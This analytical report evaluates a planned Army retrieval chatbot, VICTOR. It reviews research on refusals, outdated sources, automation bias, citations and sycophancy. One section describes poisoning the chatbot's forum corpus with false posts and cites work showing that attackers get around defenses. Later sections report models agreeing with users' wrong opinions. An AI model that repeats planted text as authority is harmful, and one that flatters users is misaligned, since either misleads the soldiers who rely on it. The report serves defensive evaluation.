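Declining too readily also makes a system less useful, as with the questions CustomGPT.ai left unanswered. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in five small models that answered questions about images of casualty care. The model that recognized treatments best, with 85 percent correct, declined only 26 percent of the questions that could not be answered from the images. The two most cautious models declined 93 percent of these questions but recognized fewer treatments.

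*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models with flawed source material. When a task involved several documents, even leading models judged correctly whether to refuse less than half the time. Larger models and longer reasoning did not help, but the researchers found that training can improve this skill. The Army could therefore ask its vendor for such training. It should also decide how often VICTOR may say "I don't know", because soldiers may stop using it if it does so too often.

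### What a better model would fix

The clearest improvement in newer models is that they make fewer unsupported claims. With the same keyword search on the civil code, the Llama model made such claims in 46 percent of its answers and GPT-5 in 8 percent. GPT-4 did well on the expert's questions, which suggests that the improvement is not steady from one generation to the next. Khan and Bhuyan tested small models, so their results don't show whether the newest models misplace fewer citations.

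Outdated documents misled even GPT-5.5 in the test by Ahmed and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 3 percent when given only the current tax code, lower than its predecessor's 11 percent. On a fixed budget, the Army would probably prevent more errors from outdated documents by labeling each edition than by paying for a stronger model.

### False posts

Someone could also deliberately add false text to VICTOR's collection so that the software repeats it as Army advice. This would be hard to do in a manual, because writers, reviewers and a publishing office all handle the text before it appears. The prototype's chatbot also used forum posts, and if it can use a post as soon as a soldier writes it, nobody has to approve the text first.

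A forum with as many members as the Army's earlier ones will have honest mistakes and jokes, and eventually a stolen password or a disloyal member. Readers of an ordinary forum can notice that a post is odd or that its author has never posted before. A chatbot that rewrites the post in a calm, official tone removes most of those clues, and the soldier can see them only by opening the link.

According to *DisarmRAG* (2025), the average success rate of earlier attacks of this kind fell from 82.3 to 22.3 percent when developers told the model to examine retrieved text critically. But the paper's main purpose was to show that attackers can get around this protection, so attacks may succeed more often than the lower figure suggests. The protection also depends on the model knowing enough to suspect the false text, which is least likely for new tactics and equipment.

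Other defenses compare the retrieved documents with each other. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for contradictions and keeps a set of documents that agree, giving more weight to reliable sources. Its experiments include cases without an attack, because such filters can also remove helpful text. This would be a serious problem for VICTOR, where a filter might remove a warning about a faulty battery because only one platoon reported it.

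The Army could avoid some of this by searching doctrine and forum posts separately and showing the results under different headings. A false post could still mislead people, but they could see that it didn't come from a manual. The Army would also need to record which posts each answer used, so that it could warn readers after removing one.

### Facts that are harmless separately

VICTOR could also reveal sensitive information without breaking any access rule. Suppose one soldier asks on the forum about cold-weather gear that his company has just received, another mentions a change in the leave schedule, and a third asks how to load a certain vehicle onto a ship. None of these posts is secret, but together they might reveal that a unit is about to deploy, and where. Under US classification rules, a compilation of unclassified facts can itself be classified.

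The problem is older than AI, but finding the pieces used to take a person time and some skill. VICTOR is meant to collect scattered information and combine it into one answer, so it could do this for anyone with an account, including someone who has stolen one. It might also combine the pieces by accident for a soldier who then shares the answer.

Permission filters do not solve this, because the user is allowed to read every document involved. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) describes search software that avoids private documents even when they are relevant. That helps when a single document is sensitive, but not when documents are sensitive only in combination. A second check on the answer could catch some cases, though it would have to recognize what the combination reveals. None of these studies measured how often document systems disclose facts in this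 way or how well any defense works, so the Army would have to measure both itself.

### What this means for VICTOR

Based on these tests, VICTOR will probably answer far better than a language model without documents, but some of its wrong answers will probably cite real sources that look relevant. The tests can't be used to estimate VICTOR's error rate, because results depend on the model, the search method and the collection, and the Army has not published details of any of them. Newer models have also come out since these tests.

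VICTOR's task is harder than the test of the three commercial products because VICTOR's documents conflict and many questions will need more than one document. It is easier than the tests on tax law and outdated medical advice because researchers chose questions for those tests where the rules had changed.

Testing VICTOR on public manuals would also be misleading. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from US military publications and defense news. GPT-5 answered 92 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without any document search. When it had to write its own answers, an AI judge gave it 67 out of 100 overall. A good score for VICTOR on well-known doctrine might therefore come mostly from the model's memory, and multiple-choice questions would raise the score further.

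### A fair test

A useful test could have about 600 questions, asked after the Army has loaded the full collection.

| Kind of question | Number | A good answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One passage of current doctrine settles it | 150 | The rule, with a link to its paragraph |
| It needs several passages | 100 | Every necessary part, each with its own source |
| The rule has changed | 100 | The rule for the equipment or date in question |
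| A manual and unit reports disagree | 100 | Both views, with a clear label on the official one |
| It contains a false assumption | 50 | A correction of the assumption |
| The collection has no answer | 100 | A plain admission, and a person or office to ask |

The questions should come from soldiers, perhaps those who have used VICTOR since August, because people who write questions with the manual open tend to copy its wording, which makes the search too easy. Many of the answers should be in unpublished reports, so that the model cannot rely on memory, and Torch Research should not see the questions beforehand. If VICTOR gave an answer to 20 percent of the questions that have none, a test with 100 such questions would measure that rate to within about 8 percentage points, while a test with 18 would measure it only to within about 18 points.

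The officers who write doctrine at Fort Leavenworth would be good graders of answers drawn from the manuals. They should work with soldiers who do the job each question is about, since a doctrine writer may be too quick to side with doctrine. Two people should grade each answer separately, without knowing which system produced it, and a third should settle disagreements, which will be common. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one physician rated 68 percent of the quoted how-to answers fully correct and the other rated 93 percent fully correct.

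AI graders could save time on simple cases. The one Ahmed and colleagues used matched the final human verdict on 92.5 percent of 200 answers. But a panel of models in the casualty-care study approved 35 of 38 answers that at least one physician had faulted. Ordinary code can compare numbers and paragraph references with the manual without an AI grader, as Cymbler and colleagues did with tax rates. Code can also check for old editions if the Army keeps a list of replacements. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) counts a document as out of date if another replaced it on or before the date in question.

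A wrong answer should lower the score more than declining to answer. For example, do Rosario and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If a system is right with probability p, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 80 percent. A system with 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones would score 25, while one with 75 right, 5 wrong and 20 declined would score 55. For questions about explosives or first aid, the penalty should probably be higher. Graders should also open every citation and record whether it supports the sentence beside it.

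To find out whether VICTOR is better than ordinary search, the Army would need to have soldiers use both. Each soldier could answer some questions with VICTOR and others with a plain search box over the same documents, in random order and with the same time limit. Graders would then score each soldier's decisions, and the Army would compare the time taken. If the search box covered fewer documents, the Army couldn't tell whether the chatbot or the larger collection had made the difference. Repeating the test with a GenAI.mil model searching VICTOR's collection would show whether the Army needs a separate chatbot.

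Security needs its own test, on a copy of the system that soldiers cannot reach. Authorized testers could measure how often false posts affect the answers and how much good material the defenses remove, and check whether combined answers reveal information that a security officer would withhold.

Human grading would be the main expense. Do Rosario and colleagues spent less than $900 on model fees to produce and grade about 12,000 answers. If the Army compared VICTOR with two other systems on all 600 questions, and two people spent ten minutes each on every answer, grading would take 600 hours. Ten graders could finish in less than two weeks, in time for the contract decision at the end of January.

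## Experiments on people who take advice from AI

The results of such a test would depend on the soldiers as well as the software, because a soldier can believe a wrong answer or ignore a right one. Psychologists call the first mistake automation bias and the second algorithm aversion. No published experiment appears to have measured either with VICTOR. However, researchers have tested military personnel on identifying aircraft and approving strikes, and civilians on looking up facts. Looking up facts is closer to what VICTOR's users will do.

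### Friendly or hostile aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. They then usually received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Kahn is the analyst who later commented on VICTOR for WIRED.

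People who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20 percent of the AI's suggestions. The rate was 25 percent among people with some background in AI and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But the differences are fairly small, and the figures count every change of answer, whether the AI was right or wrong, so the people who switched least may have avoided bad advice or missed good advice.

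*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent. These figures account for age, sex, background in AI and skill in the practice rounds.

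Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference. However, the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. Cadets also differ from the sergeants who usually lead squads, and the researchers recommend repeating the experiment with noncommissioned officers.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to count cadets who already had the right answer and kept it as having rejected the advice. The design should have produced about 524 easy rounds in which a cadet got AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9), and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right.

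The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Giving more weight to an extensively tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. The Combined Arms Command describes VICTOR's contents as "trusted" and "authoritative", which will probably make soldiers more willing to follow its answers.

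### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested decisions with much higher stakes. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a replica of real targeting software. They were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information closed the gap. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

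A preference for human sources doesn't show that the participants made better decisions. They also knew that nobody would die, and they may have been more careful than a tired officer with many targets to review.

Soldiers may be less wary of VICTOR than of targeting software. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal and people kept some control. The survey measured attitudes toward AI in strategic decisions, so the officers might act differently when looking up a rule on a phone.

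### When people do not know the answer

Participants in the aircraft experiments could see the aircraft and had already given an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. A soldier who asks VICTOR how to set up an antenna often has no answer of his own to compare with the reply.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong.

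In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3 percent. In another, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 28 to 10 percent while raising average confidence from about 30 to 76. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised accuracy with AI to 17 percent, but people without AI got 33 percent right under the same terms. The AI's answers had much the same effect when they appeared unrequested.

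These experiments show how people treat a wrong answer when they know little about the subject. They don't show whether AI does more harm than good overall, because the AI was almost always wrong. A soldier's equivalent of "I don't know" is to open the manual or find the unit's specialist, and an instant answer could make both less likely. This is another reason for VICTOR to report when its documents contain no answer.

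The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, with or without time pressure. In the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time but also showed less of the aircraft, so time pressure may not have been the cause.

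### Do citations make people check?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of links to sources, which Alex Miller presented as VictorBot's protection against errors. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions with replies from an AI that was right half the time. Some replies included links to sources, some an explanation, and some both.

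| The AI's reply | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted the wrong answers so often because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Links alone made people less likely to accept wrong answers. An explanation made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and canceled most of the benefit of the links. The prototype's replies, with a written answer and cited threads, most resemble the answers in the last row. People accepted wrong answers of that kind almost as often as wrong answers with no support.

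Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer only 37 percent of the time, although the sources were real and generally accurate. Those who had links but ignored them were right 24 percent of the time. The difference may be partly because careful people click more. In a smaller study, 16 people who thought aloud as they worked used the sources far more often. VICTOR's testers may likewise check more than ordinary soldiers will.

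Citations can also increase trust even when people don't check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues let 303 people ask a chatbot whatever they liked. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Some participants saw answers with random links taken from other people's questions. They trusted these answers less than answers with relevant links but, according to the abstract, more than answers with none. People checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10 percent.

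Explanations may still be worth including in VICTOR's replies. If people behaved as they did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and the AI were right 90 percent of the time, they would make the right decision about 74 percent of the time with explanations and links (0.9 × 79.9 + 0.1 × 23.1), and about 69 percent of the time with links alone. But people catch fewer of the AI's errors when it adds explanations, so for a question about explosives, the Army might reasonably prefer the shorter reply, or just show the paragraph from the manual.

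However, people would probably behave differently with a more accurate system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varies, so soldiers may check VICTOR less if it improves.

Visible contradictions help people notice errors. In Kim's experiment, one reply included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share only about half. People agreed with 70 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it was consistent. If VICTOR blends an old manual and a new one into a smooth paragraph, soldiers won't see the contradictions that could have alerted them to an error.

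### Agreeable chatbots

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, worried about sycophancy in VICTOR, the tendency of language models to agree with users instead of correcting them. IBTimes UK quotes him as saying he could imagine it being "particularly worrisome in a context of intelligence analysis". Semafor attributed the warning to "some experts" and applied it to high-stakes combat, a broader claim than Scharre's quoted remark. An analyst who already suspects that an enemy unit is about to move could ask a chatbot for signs of it and get a persuasive list that omits the evidence against it.

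*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by the Princeton researchers Batista and Griffiths (2026), tested this effect with a number game. The researchers told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them another sequence that was meant to help. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tended to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two.

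| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random, from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.1, had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People became slightly more confident, and few found the rule. A version told to be enthusiastic and validating did no worse than the ordinary one (11.8 percent found the rule), so praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples.

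Even a perfectly logical person can fall into this trap. Suppose the sequences use only the even numbers from 2 to 20. Exactly 8 sequences consist of consecutive even numbers, such as 8-10-12, but 1,000 fit the broader rule of any three even numbers. If someone thinks the two rules are equally likely and then sees 8-10-12, Bayes' rule for updating beliefs gives:

P(narrow) / P(broad) = (1/8) / (1/1,000) = 125

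If 8-10-12 was a random example of the true rule, the person should now be more than 99 percent sure of the narrow rule, because a random sequence of even numbers would not fit that rule 992 times out of 1,000. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it matched the person's guess, the sequence would have appeared under either rule, so it is not evidence for either.

Batista and Griffiths point out that their game was abstract and had low stakes. The study didn't test anything like targeting decisions, though IBTimes UK wrote that the result had "obvious implications" for them.

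### Looking up a rule and testing an idea

Sycophancy should matter less when a soldier looks up a rule, because the approved text is the same whatever the soldier believes. If the manual sets the turn-back point for a drone at 40 percent battery charge, the soldier can check that in one paragraph. The danger is that the soldier adds an opinion ("I think it's 25 percent, right?") and doesn't read the paragraph. Batista and Griffiths cite a test of seven families of models in which the models agreed with a stated wrong opinion about 64 percent of the time on average. VICTOR might do better with access to the manual's text, and its developers could easily test this by asking the same question with and without the wrong opinion.

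The search can also favor the user's view, even if the model is neutral. Asking why a ridge is the best place to launch a drone will tend to bring up passages that favor ridges, whereas asking where to launch one should bring up a wider selection.

The number game is a better comparison for questions that the manuals don't cover. Suppose a battalion loses several drone teams on an exercise and its staff believe that the opposing force traced the teams' radios. If they ask VICTOR for similar cases, it could return five genuine reports about radio tracing and none about footprints, vehicle tracks or a careless lookout. The staff would become surer of their explanation without learning whether it was right. Asking VICTOR for cases that don't fit the explanation would probably help, although the number game offers only modest evidence for this.

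The Army could also make VICTOR more sycophantic by accident. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people rated agreeable replies as better and were more willing to reuse the AI that gave them. If the Combined Arms Command asks VICTOR's testers only whether they liked an answer, it may reward answers that agree with the testers over answers that are correct.

### Faster answers, and what people learn from them

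AI help can save time if people can see the evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues had 162 people check AI-written statements about three articles on threatened animals. About 30 percent of the statements were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched each statement, and a third had an explanation from a second AI.

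People took 46 seconds per correct judgment with the full article, 33 with the passages and 25 with the AI explanation. Overall accuracy was between 81 and 86 percent, with no statistically significant difference between the groups, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. Judging by the published averages, people accepted about 26 percent of the wrong statements with the full article, 19 percent with the passages and 59 percent with the AI explanation. The passages made people somewhat too suspicious, as they also rejected about 16 percent of the right statements.

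This favors having VICTOR show the relevant paragraph rather than explain why its answer is correct. The researchers had told the second AI to justify each statement, so a more balanced explanation might do less harm. For statements that summarized or listed several points, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the AI explanation, so a soldier with a complicated question should be able to open the whole chapter.

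The experiments by Irons's, Kim's and Marcoccia's teams did not test what people remembered a week later, so they did not establish whether ready answers weaken learning. A soldier who searches a manual may learn where things are and notice a warning he wasn't looking for, while one who gets the answer from VICTOR may have more time to practice. The Army could find out by having one group train with VICTOR and another with manuals, then giving both the same task a month later without their phones. Remembering matters more for skills that soldiers need when the network is down than for a part number they will look up every time.

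### The motor pool and the field

The U.S. Army Combined Arms Command promises "instant answers" to both a squad leader in the motor pool and a company commander in the field. The squad leader usually has time to check. Suppose VICTOR gets 5 percent of repairs wrong and each mistake wastes two hours. If reading the cited passage takes half a minute and exposes 80 percent of the errors, roughly as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, checking saves an average of 4.8 minutes per question (0.05 × 0.8 × 120). The squad leader may also have the vehicle in front of him and a mechanic nearby. But the participants in that experiment knew their job was to find errors, while he just wants to fix the truck. VICTOR could show him the passage without making him click, especially for brakes and other repairs where a mistake could injure someone.

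The company commander has more to lose and less time to check. If VICTOR gives her poor advice on where to launch drones, she may find out only when the enemy attacks the launch site. She probably has more training than the squad leader, which may help her spot a strange answer. People who did better in the practice rounds of the aircraft experiment were slightly less likely to change their answers. But if she is new to drones, her general experience could make her more confident without helping her judge the advice.

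While a commander is planning, an officer on her staff can open the manual and call the unit that wrote a report. The commander could also sketch her own plan first, then ask VICTOR for anything in doctrine and recent reports that counts against it. Participants in the aircraft experiments also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, but those experiments didn't test whether answering first made them harder to mislead.
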